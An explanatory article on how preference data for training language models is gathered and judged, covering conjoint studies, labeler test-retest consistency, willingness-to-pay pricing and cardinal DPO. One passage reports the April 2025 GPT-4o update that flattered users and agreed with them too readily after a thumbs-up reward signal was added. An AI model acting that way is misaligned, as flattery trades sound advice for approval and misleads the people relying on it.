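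Letting preferences vary between people solves most of this problem. Suppose half of the commuters score driving 4 points above either bus, and the other half score either bus 4 points above driving. Each person still follows the multinomial logit, but the blue bus now takes its riders almost entirely from the red bus, and the share who drive falls only from 50% to about 49%. Hierarchical Bayes models of conjoint data let preferences vary in this way, as does the model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted to Arena. A reward model with one score per response does not, so near-duplicates in a set of responses distort its predictions.

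### Language models as respondents

Conjoint studies need many answers from people, which are expensive to collect, so several researchers have tried asking language models instead. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, tested this on a conjoint study of COVID-19 vaccines. They took 50 real answers and added as many as 1,000 simulated ones from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding real answers steadily reduced the error in the estimated part-worths, but adding simulated answers did not, and with most of the models it increased the error.

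*Large Language Models for Market Research* reports more success using simulated answers as evidence about people's choices. Its method uses a small set of real answers to learn how people's choices relate to the model's, then corrects the remaining simulated answers. It reached the same accuracy with 24.9% to 79.8% less human data. The journal version discloses that OpenAI funded the research.

Newer models' choices are closer to people's. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories. As in a conjoint study, the researchers randomly varied features such as income, age at death and hardship at work. GPT-5.4 picked the same story as a given person about 66% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 61% of the time. The model can agree with people more often than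 they agree with each other because its answers contain less random variation and tend to follow the majority.

GPT-5.4 was better at predicting people's choices than at matching the trade-offs those choices implied. Relative to income, its choices implied a value for a longer life about 45% higher than people's, and a value for avoiding hardship at work about 30% lower. The human estimates were imprecise enough that these gaps could be due to chance. When the model reasoned before answering, it predicted choices slightly better, but its implied value was about 127% too high for a longer life and about 75% too high for avoiding hardship. The gap for a longer life was too large to be explained by chance. When the model answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

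Simulated respondents are weakest at showing how people differ. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on an average pair of stories, 20% of people truly prefer the one the majority rejects. When they told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions, its choices didn't get meaningfully closer to that respondent's.

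## Asking the same people the same question again

When 60% of answers favour response A, a developer can ask the same people again to find out whether they are wavering or disagreeing with one another. If everyone picks A with a 60% chance each time, a person's two answers match 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). If 60 people always pick A and 40 always pick B, each person's two answers always match. In both cases, answers from two different people match about half the time.

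Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Write $p_i$ for the chance that person $i$ picks A, and $\bar p$ for the average of these chances. The variation in the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{wavering within people}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{lasting differences between people}}$$

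When each person answers only once, a developer can measure how often labelers disagree, but not how much of that disagreement comes from individuals wavering and how much from lasting differences between people. Agreement between labelers still sets a minimum for their test-retest reliability. Lasting differences can't reduce disagreement, so people on average match their own earlier answers at least as often as they match someone else's. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If their wavering was random, they would have repeated their own answers at least that often, but the figure doesn't show how much more often.

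### Who should get the kidney

Some of the best evidence on repeatability comes from surveys about moral choices. These surveys are modeled on the Moral Machine, a 2018 study that asked people what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm somebody. Researchers fitted models to people's choices and looked for ways to combine them into a single decision rule. A 2020 project applied the same approach to kidney exchanges, using people's choices between patients to break ties. Such surveys almost always ask each question only once.

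Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants some of the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. Participants saw descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, shown once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

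The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one easy pair from the second study, both patients had waited five years, but one would gain more years of life, had an elderly dependent, could work more hours and was less obese. In one controversial pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and could work twice as many hours as the first.

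The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82. The researchers analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. For each person and pair of patients, they measured stability as the share of answers favouring the patient that person chose more often. Stability can't be lower than 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%.

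Average stability was about 99% on every easy pair. The table shows the results for the pairs that the researchers expected to be controversial.

| Pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, first | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Study One, second | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, third | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
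| Study Two, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Two of the pairs turned out not to be controversial. On the other four, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. (The abstract gives 10% to 18%, but the paper's tables support the narrower range.) Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from people changing their answers and how much from lasting differences between people. On the pair that split participants almost evenly, stability averaged 0.864 with a standard deviation of 0.144, so the variance within people is about $0.864-0.864^2-0.144^2$, or 0.10. The total variance is $0.529\times0.471$, or 0.25. People changing their answers therefore accounted for about two fifths of the variance, and lasting differences between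 people accounted for the rest. Two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for answers from different people. A single reward model fitted to one answer per person would treat all of this variation as noise.

### Why people changed their answers

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the wavering. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the evenly split pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

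The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the difference in stability either. In the second study, the patients in one easy pair and in all three controversial pairs differed on five features, yet stability was 99% on the easy pair and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones.

The data best support the explanation that people changed their answers when they rated the two patients about equally. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, a larger gap between a participant's scores for the two patients was associated with more stable answers (rank correlation 0.54), as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. However, the researchers seem to have estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the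 repeated pairs, so the score gap and the stability of the answers aren't fully independent.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that didn't repeat. They also had more participants, 404 of whom completed at least three of five sessions, and described each patient by eight features. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and again did so more often when the choice was close. About two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, and if they were less careful than those who stayed, the true rates are higher.

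A person who changes an answer may also have changed how they decide. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions and used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on an average of 79.6% of pairs. Models fitted to simulated participants who always followed the same rule agreed on 88.6%, so the small amount of data per session explains only some of the disagreement.

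Boerstler and colleagues took the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the gap could also appear if people kept the same priorities and wavered on close calls, because the model for each session would then be trained on slightly different answers.

They were also surprised that models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person. But each model compared between people used all of a participant's sessions, while each model compared within a person used only one. The extra data makes the models of different people more accurate, so the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others is probably wider than six points.

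Keswani and colleagues found signs that some participants changed how they decided, for example by considering fewer features as the sessions went on. Others seemed to vary at random. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants. When a participant's answers change, it is also unclear which one a developer should use, because the choices alone don't show why they changed. The later answer is probably better if the person has thought harder about the problem, and the earlier one if they have grown tired and started taking shortcuts.

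Wavering also matters for adaptive questionnaires, since they focus on close calls. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated two kinds of noise. With response noise, a person's priorities stay fixed but their answers to close calls can vary, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With preference noise, the priorities themselves vary from one answer to the next. Suppose one patient is slightly better than another in every respect. Response noise will often lead people to pick the worse patient, because the gap is small. Preference noise won't, as long as people only change how much each feature matters and not which direction is better.

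Adaptive questioning learned faster than random questioning under response noise, but under preference noise it did so only when the noise was small. Adaptive questioning did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, when the simulated people changed their priorities drastically partway through and the patients had many features. The adaptive methods had chosen their questions based on answers that no longer applied.

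### Answers with no preference behind them

Both kinds of noise are variation around an underlying preference, and survey researchers have long doubted that people always have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Researchers call answers like these non-attitudes. People with no opinion on a subject may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

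In other cases people do care about the subject but work out an answer only when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the data used to train language models has these problems, and looks for evidence in two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated responses from 1 to 100, usually after several models had answered the same prompt. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

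To find near-repeats, the researchers used a program that represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers. They looked for pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

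In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, one person had rated the same model's response to the same prompt twice. The researchers sorted these cases by hand, mainly by judging whether someone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange.

The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including one where a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like artifacts of the rating task. In one of them, the model had only repeated the user's prompt, and a person rated this 47 and 1. The researchers counted only one case as a genuine preference that the person hadn't fully settled. In that case, the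 model agreed that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, and the person rated its reply 63 and 85.

PluriHarms also contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, the first prompt asked for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One labeler rated the first prompt 100 for harm and the second 0.

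Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent labelers affect the verdict on a prompt. They classified a prompt as harmful if most of a small group of labelers rated it above 50. They found that removing the more inconsistent labelers changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the labelers also rated harm 13 points higher on average.

### How much the ratings show

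These examples are a good reason to retest labelers, but the percentages are less convincing. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In more than half of the pairs, people gave different ratings to different responses, which a preference dataset is supposed to record.

The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using 43,933 pairs. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, and most began with three or four models answering the same prompt. Those opening responses alone make roughly 40,000 pairs, so the larger set probably consists mostly of different responses to the same prompt.

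The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the ratings differed. We can't calculate how often people changed their minds without knowing how many exact repeats received similar ratings. The sorting is also uncertain because the researchers judged the exchanges, not what the participants were thinking. The other responses a participant saw might also explain some of the variation. For example, a plain greeting could reasonably get a lower rating next to three warmer ones than next to three broken ones.

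The 35.7% figure for PluriHarms includes four pairs of prompts that the researchers thought deserved different ratings. For example, they expected people to rate a graphic request about animal abuse as more harmful than a milder one. These four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations. After accounting for the expected differences, the researchers classified 11.6% of the observations as strongly inconsistent.

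The 18.6% figure has a more basic problem, because it isn't based on repeated questions at all. For this analysis, the researchers took all the prompts on one theme and calculated how much a labeler's ratings varied:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a labeler's ratings within one theme}}{\text{expected variance for a random set of that labeler's ratings}}$$

A labeler can score high on this measure by noticing real differences between prompts. In PluriHarms, a question about where the chief executive of Goldman Sachs went to college has an average harm rating of 6, and one about the personal details a school records on its students has an average of 51. If both belong to a privacy theme, a labeler who rates them 5 and 80 contributes more variance than one who rates both 50. Removing labelers who score as inconsistent could therefore remove some of the most discerning ones.

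The researchers also used groups of only five labelers to decide each verdict. They counted 17 changed verdicts when they drew the groups from the more consistent half of the labelers, and 11 when they drew them from the less consistent half. Some close verdicts would change by chance between any two groups of five, and the paper doesn't report how many.

The evidence from reworded prompts is stronger, and it bears on an objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss, which is that developers already have statistical models that handle inconsistency, for instance by estimating how reliable each labeler is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful when people waver between legitimate considerations. If someone picks a response in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference. But they argue that developers should discard non-attitudes and improve questions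 that people misread, and that a model that treats both as noise can't show which remedy is needed.

Two PluriHarms pairs show when the objection works. The first is two wordings of a question about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. About 22% of labelers rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. The individual changes cancelled out, so averaging across enough labelers would solve the problem. For the reactor prompts, 24% of labelers changed their ratings by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. More labelers wouldn't remove that difference. A statistical model could correct for it, but only if the developer had tried several wordings.

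This comparison still depends on the researchers' judgment that the two reactor prompts ask the same question. Some labelers may have read the request to maximise power as a question about efficiency, in which case the prompts meant different things to them.

In the kidney studies, people changed their answers mostly when the choice was close, and a noise model seems adequate for that. It is less adequate when the question's wording pushes many people's answers in the same direction.

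The PRISM and PluriHarms results all concern ratings, which can change for reasons that don't affect comparisons. Someone who rates everything 20 points higher on a good day would still pick the same winner from each pair. Earlier studies of conflicts between formats suggest that we can't assume comparisons are as unstable as ratings, or as stable as they should be.

### Retesting comparisons of responses

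In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair used stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

The ten people preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had originally called a response "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The overall figure is also rough because it comes from only ten people. In some of the 24 mismatches, people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

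On the controversial kidney pairs, by comparison, two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time. Participants in the memory study may have wavered more because they were comparing long pieces of text rather than short lists of features. The researchers also picked pairs where the stored information made a substantial difference, so the result may not apply to ordinary preference data.

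Retesting helps a developer estimate how accurate a reward model could be. The researchers trained a model that predicted participants' choices 72.8% of the time on the "much better" pairs, and described this as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But the retest rate is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, because both answers in a retest contain noise, whereas a perfect model would always predict the answer that a person is more likely to give.

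If people had the same chance $q$ of giving their more likely answer on every pair, their two answers would match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, ignoring ties. Setting this equal to 0.739 gives $q=0.85$, so a perfect model would be right 85% of the time. If people were instead completely certain about 48% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, the retest rate would be the same, but a perfect model would be right only 74% of the time. The reward model may therefore have almost reached its limit, or it may have another 12 points to gain.

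The researchers trained and tested the model on "much better" pairs because people answered those more consistently. This gives cleaner data, but it leaves out many of the close calls where a developer would most need help.

Adding repeats to an ordinary labeling project is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per labeler. This would usually be enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to separate good labelers from average ones. For a labeler who gives the same answer 80% of the time, the rate measured from 20 repeats would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

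### When repeatable answers measure the wrong thing

People can answer consistently without providing the information a developer wants. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking which response is more helpful. One labeler may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same answers on a retest, but their pooled answers wouldn't measure any one of these qualities. A developer would need another way to discover this, such as interviewing labelers about how they understood the question.

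Labelers may also judge a quality by something that only resembles it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were, and preferred responses that agreed with them. In PRISM, people's explanations for their choices were more closely related to their impressions of a response than to measurable features of its text. Someone who says they chose a response because it was factual may be accurately reporting that it seemed factual, even if the response was wrong.

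What people say they value in general can also differ from the reasons they give for particular choices. Before talking to any models, PRISM participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, and the importance of a response reflecting their values at 54.2. When they explained their choices, safety fell to 72.1 and values rose to 67.0. Part of the increase may come from who answered, because participants could mark a reason as not applicable, and in unguided conversations they did so for values about a fifth of the time. Neither set of answers is obviously the right one to train on, since a person may care a lot about safety but have little reason to mention it when every response is safe.

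OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after release. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account published that May, OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in small tests before the release had seemed to like the new version.

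Consistent, honest ratings could have caused this. If people reliably enjoy agreement, a retest would confirm that they like the flattering response, but it wouldn't show whether the response gave them good advice or whether they would still be glad of it a week later.

Developers could instead look at what people do, for instance by counting votes on online answers. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues studied 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level, and had another model score all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and style of expression.

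When the target engagement level was higher, the models' answers contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real platforms, answers with more votes tended to have stronger emotional appeal and more striking expression, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A rule that predicted the target level of a model's answers was useless for predicting engagement with real answers, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04 across four model families.

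This study compares the models' criteria for an engaging answer with real votes. It doesn't compare votes with what people say they prefer, so it can't show that people misreport their tastes. It also doesn't show that explicit reasoning makes an answer worse. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signals of engagement rather than direct measures of preference, because votes also depend on how many people saw an answer and when. Ranking answers only against others to the same question removes some of these differences, but an early answer can still collect more votes than a better one posted later.

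## Willingness to pay for a better answer

Upvoting an answer on Quora or giving a chatbot's response a high rating is free, so people can do either without thinking about how much they care. Economists prefer to measure a preference by what someone would give up to get what they prefer. Willingness to pay expresses how much better one response is than another in money, which people already use to compare very different things.

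Getting people to state the most they would pay for a better answer is difficult. Buyers who expect to be charged the amount they state have a reason to understate it, and people who will never be charged have no financial reason to be accurate.

### Making the honest price the best one

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes the reason to misstate a price. Suppose someone values a mug at $4, meaning they would be equally happy with the mug or the money. They state a price, then a random draw sets the selling price between $0 and $10. If the selling price is at or below their stated price, they must buy the mug at the selling price. Otherwise there is no sale.

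The table shows what the person gains, which is $4 minus whatever they pay.

| Drawn price | Gain after stating $2 | Gain after stating $4 | Gain after stating $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $3 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $5 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |
| $7 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the mug is worth $4 to someone. Stating $6 instead changes the outcome only when the drawn price falls between $4 and $6, and then they pay more than the mug is worth to them. Stating $2 changes it only when the drawn price falls between $2 and $4, and then they miss a chance to buy the mug for less than $4. The procedure is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misstating their value, because the stated price affects only whether they buy and not how much they pay.

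If every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely, the average gain from stating a price $b$ is

$$G(b)=\frac{1}{10}\int_0^b (4-p)\,dp=\frac{4b-b^2/2}{10}$$

The average gain is 80 cents for stating the honest price and 60 cents for stating either $2 or $6. In general, a price that is wrong by $d$ dollars lowers the average gain by $d^2/20$ dollars, so an error of 50 cents costs only about one cent. People therefore have good reason to avoid wild guesses but hardly any reason to work out their price exactly.

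A Vickrey auction uses the same principle. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so other people's bids replace the random draw.

Marketing researchers have adapted the idea to conjoint studies that include price as a feature. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes two versions of this incentive-aligned conjoint analysis. In the first, from 2005, a participant makes a series of choices, and the researcher picks one at random and carries it out. Since any choice could be carried out, the participant has a reason to answer all of them honestly.

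The 2005 version works only if the researcher can supply every product on offer, while the 2007 version needs just one real product. The researcher uses the participant's choices to calculate how much the participant would pay for it. For example, if the product's features add 2.0 to its score and each dollar of price subtracts 0.5, the calculated price is $4. The researcher then uses that price in the random draw as if the participant had stated it. Participants who exaggerate in the conjoint questions could raise the calculated price and have to buy the product for more than it is worth to them.

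### How much people overstate

Most studies only ask people what they would pay, so their results are subject to hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies that measured both stated and real prices for the same consumer product or service. Across 115 comparisons, stated prices were 21% higher than real ones on average. In 16 of them, people understated what they would pay.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people directly what they would pay overstates real prices less than indirect methods such as conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products. For ordinary convenience goods, their model predicts that direct questions overstate prices by 9% and indirect methods by 19%. For specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing, the figures are 28% and 40%. Pricing textbooks often recommend conjoint analysis over direct questions, on the grounds that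 a direct question makes people think unusually hard about money, while choosing between products resembles shopping.

One possible reason is that people make their first choice in a conjoint study almost at random and then try to stay consistent with it. They may also pay more attention to how a price compares with the others on offer than to the amount itself. The evidence for indirect methods is more limited, since only 30 of the 115 comparisons used them.

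Even the real prices depend on how researchers run a study. The predicted overstatement from direct questions rose from 9% to 33% in studies where people first practised in mock auctions. People may bid too much in real auctions until they have practised, in which case studies without practice would understate the gap.

Other reviews find a larger bias. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Saghera and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 159 comparisons of stated and actual prices from 50 papers. Stated prices averaged 3.2 times actual ones, with ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. Pooling the results statistically lowered the ratio to 1.79. The review also found that the surveys of stated and actual prices often differed in other ways, so some of the gap may be unrelated to whether the money was real.

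For AI training, the average size of the bias matters less than how much it varies between improvements. If a labeler overstates every price by 21%, or even by a factor of three, the relative importance of each improvement stays the same. But if the labeler overstates some prices by 28% and others by 9%, as Schmidt and Bijmolt predict for specialty and convenience goods, the labeler would price an improvement worth $4.50 at $5.76 and one worth $5.00 at $5.45. The less valuable improvement would then look more important. Correcting medical advice may be more like a specialty good than fixing a typo is, because its value is harder to judge.

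### Why comparisons can't weigh one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum base their case for prices on their proof that no algorithm using only comparisons can always choose the best model. The proof uses just two models and two prompts.

Suppose model A gives the better answer to a question about medication, and model B writes the better birthday poem. One developer runs a health service and values the better medical answer at 100 and the better poem at 0.2. Another runs a greeting-card company and values them the other way around. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their labelers produce identical comparison data. An algorithm that receives only this data must return the same model to both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the two datasets remain identical.

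The proof assumes that the developer's preferences fully determine every comparison, so the labels never vary in a way that could reveal how strong those preferences are. It also assumes that labelers compare only responses to the same prompt. If a labeler could say whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better poem, that choice would distinguish the two developers.

Choices involving chance could even show how large the difference is. The health service should be indifferent between a certainty of the better poem and a 1 in 500 chance of the better medical answer, since $100/500=0.2$. Whitfill and Slocum mention these lottery choices as a subject for future research. The theorem is therefore a good argument for asking labelers to compare improvements across prompts, but prices are only one way to do that.

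### Training on prices

Suppose a labeler would pay $w_i$ to replace response $y_i$ with a better response $y_i'$. Whitfill and Slocum train the reward model so that the gap between the two scores is as close as possible to that price:

$$\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

They also have a version of DPO, which they call cardinal DPO, or CDPO. It replaces the reward model's score with the DPO score $s(x,y)$:

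$$\min_\pi \sum_i \big(s(x_i,y_i')-s(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

Suppose a labeler prices a corrected medical answer at 5 and a corrected spelling mistake at 0.2. At the start of training, the score gap is zero for both pairs, and ordinary DPO pushes equally hard to widen each one. CDPO pushes 25 times as hard on the medical pair because its push is proportional to the difference between the price and the current gap. CDPO stops pushing when the gap reaches the price, whereas DPO keeps pushing, though more and more weakly.

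Whitfill and Slocum prove that reinforcement learning with the price-trained reward model always finds the best available model, given enough prices to cover every prompt and response. The proof assumes that each price equals the true difference in value between two responses, and that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much to the labeler as $1.

### The CardinalPrefs dataset

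Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to compare more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, the labelers ranked the two responses and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one. They said this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, is public.

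Each pair in the training data has a price from only one labeler. Several labelers judged a small separate set, and their answers matched about 67% of the time. There seems to be no test-retest data, so we don't know whether a labeler who prices an improvement at $3 today would still say $3 next week, or $10.

The researchers checked the quality of the prices in three ways. First, they plotted the distribution of prices, which was more peaked than a logistic curve and had fewer extreme values. They took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the logistic curve in that model describes how a person's answers would vary if they judged the same pair repeatedly. The plot shows how the value of an improvement varies from one pair to the next, which the model does not restrict. Testing the model's assumption would require several judgments of each pair.

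Second, they presented one randomly chosen example of a high price and one of a low price. The low price, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". The high price, 6.34, was for an answer about data structures instead of a response that read only "#NAME?". Spreadsheets display this error when they interpret text as a formula, so the original response may have been lost during data handling. The labeler was right to give the error message a low value, but the example is weak evidence of whether people can price realistic improvements.

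Third, they trained one model on the prices (CDPO) and another on the comparisons alone (DPO), then used both to predict prices for new pairs. The price-trained model's squared error was 56% lower. Some advantage was inevitable because CDPO, unlike DPO, minimises that error. Training on squared error also makes a model's predictions more cautious where prices are hard to predict, which reduces the error even if the model is no better at identifying which improvements matter. A fairer test would first multiply the DPO scores by the constant that best fits them to the prices.

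### Choosing between sets of three responses

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment is their most convincing. Labelers considered two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they compared and priced the two responses, then they said which model they preferred overall. Training could change only one number, $\theta$, the fraction of the time the final model would answer like the first model.

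Because only $\theta$ can be adjusted, the score gap between the two models' responses is the same for every prompt, $g=\beta\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. CDPO minimises $\sum_i (g-w_i)^2$, where $w_i$ is the price for prompt $i$, negative if the labeler preferred the second model's response. This sum is smallest when $g$ equals the average of the three prices, so CDPO favours the model whose responses have the higher total price. DPO favours the model that wins on at least two of the three prompts. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up prices predicts people's overall preferences better than counting wins.

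CDPO, which adds up the prices, chose the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, while DPO, which counts wins, did so in 83.3%. They disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. Both choices counted as correct when the labeler liked the two models equally, which must have happened in 12 of those cases. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

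The difference is large, but two details of the study may have increased it. People who have just priced three improvements can easily add up the prices and answer accordingly, so the overall preference may not be independent evidence. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising. If the 401 cases include answers from that pilot, the estimate is probably too high.

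### Training language models on the prices

The second experiment used simulated prices. The researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model on CardinalPrefs and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, on pairs of responses from a large public dataset. CDPO used the exact difference between the two scores in each pair, while DPO used only which score was higher. According to the same reward model, CDPO improved responses 50% more than DPO did. By step 2,000 of more than 14,000, CDPO had overtaken DPO's final result.

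Whitfill and Slocum conclude that collecting prices would be worthwhile even if it meant gathering only a tenth as much data. But the simulated prices contained no errors and came from the same function used to grade the results. The experiment shows how valuable perfect information about preference strength could be, and a labeler's quick estimate would probably be far less valuable.

The third experiment trained the same language model on the real prices. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favoured the same response as the labeler, on pairs left out of its training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rated the importance of each improvement and classified it as substance or style. The last row shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-4's.

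| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the labeler's price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does no better than DPO overall, but it does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on style, which is the pattern one would hope for from prices. The two methods score within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the prices changed the model's priorities without making it more capable.

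However, the results are weak. Random guessing would match the labeler on 50% of pairs, so neither method learned much about which responses people prefer. The style figures exactly match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, or 12 and 10 out of 18, so that row may come from very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the difference is about ten wins. This is small enough to be chance, and the researchers report no margin of error for it.

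The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The table uses 0.1. With 0.01, CDPO matched the labeler on 65% of pairs and DPO on 50%. With 0.25, both matched on 34%. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at all three values, but 34% is much worse than guessing, so CDPO needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

CDPO differs from DPO in its formula as well as its data, so the formula alone could explain some of the results. When Tang and Feng trained models on best-of-five choices, most of the improvement came from the formula rather than the richer question. An earlier method called IPO also uses a squared error, but with ordinary comparisons, and aims for the same score gap on every pair. Training with IPO on CardinalPrefs would show how much the prices contribute. Nobody seems to have run this test, or to have repeated any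 of the three experiments since their publication in August 2025.

### What a labeler's price measures

The payments in CardinalPrefs were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum say real payments would be ideal but are hard to arrange for language models, and they cite economic research in which stated and real prices were fairly similar.

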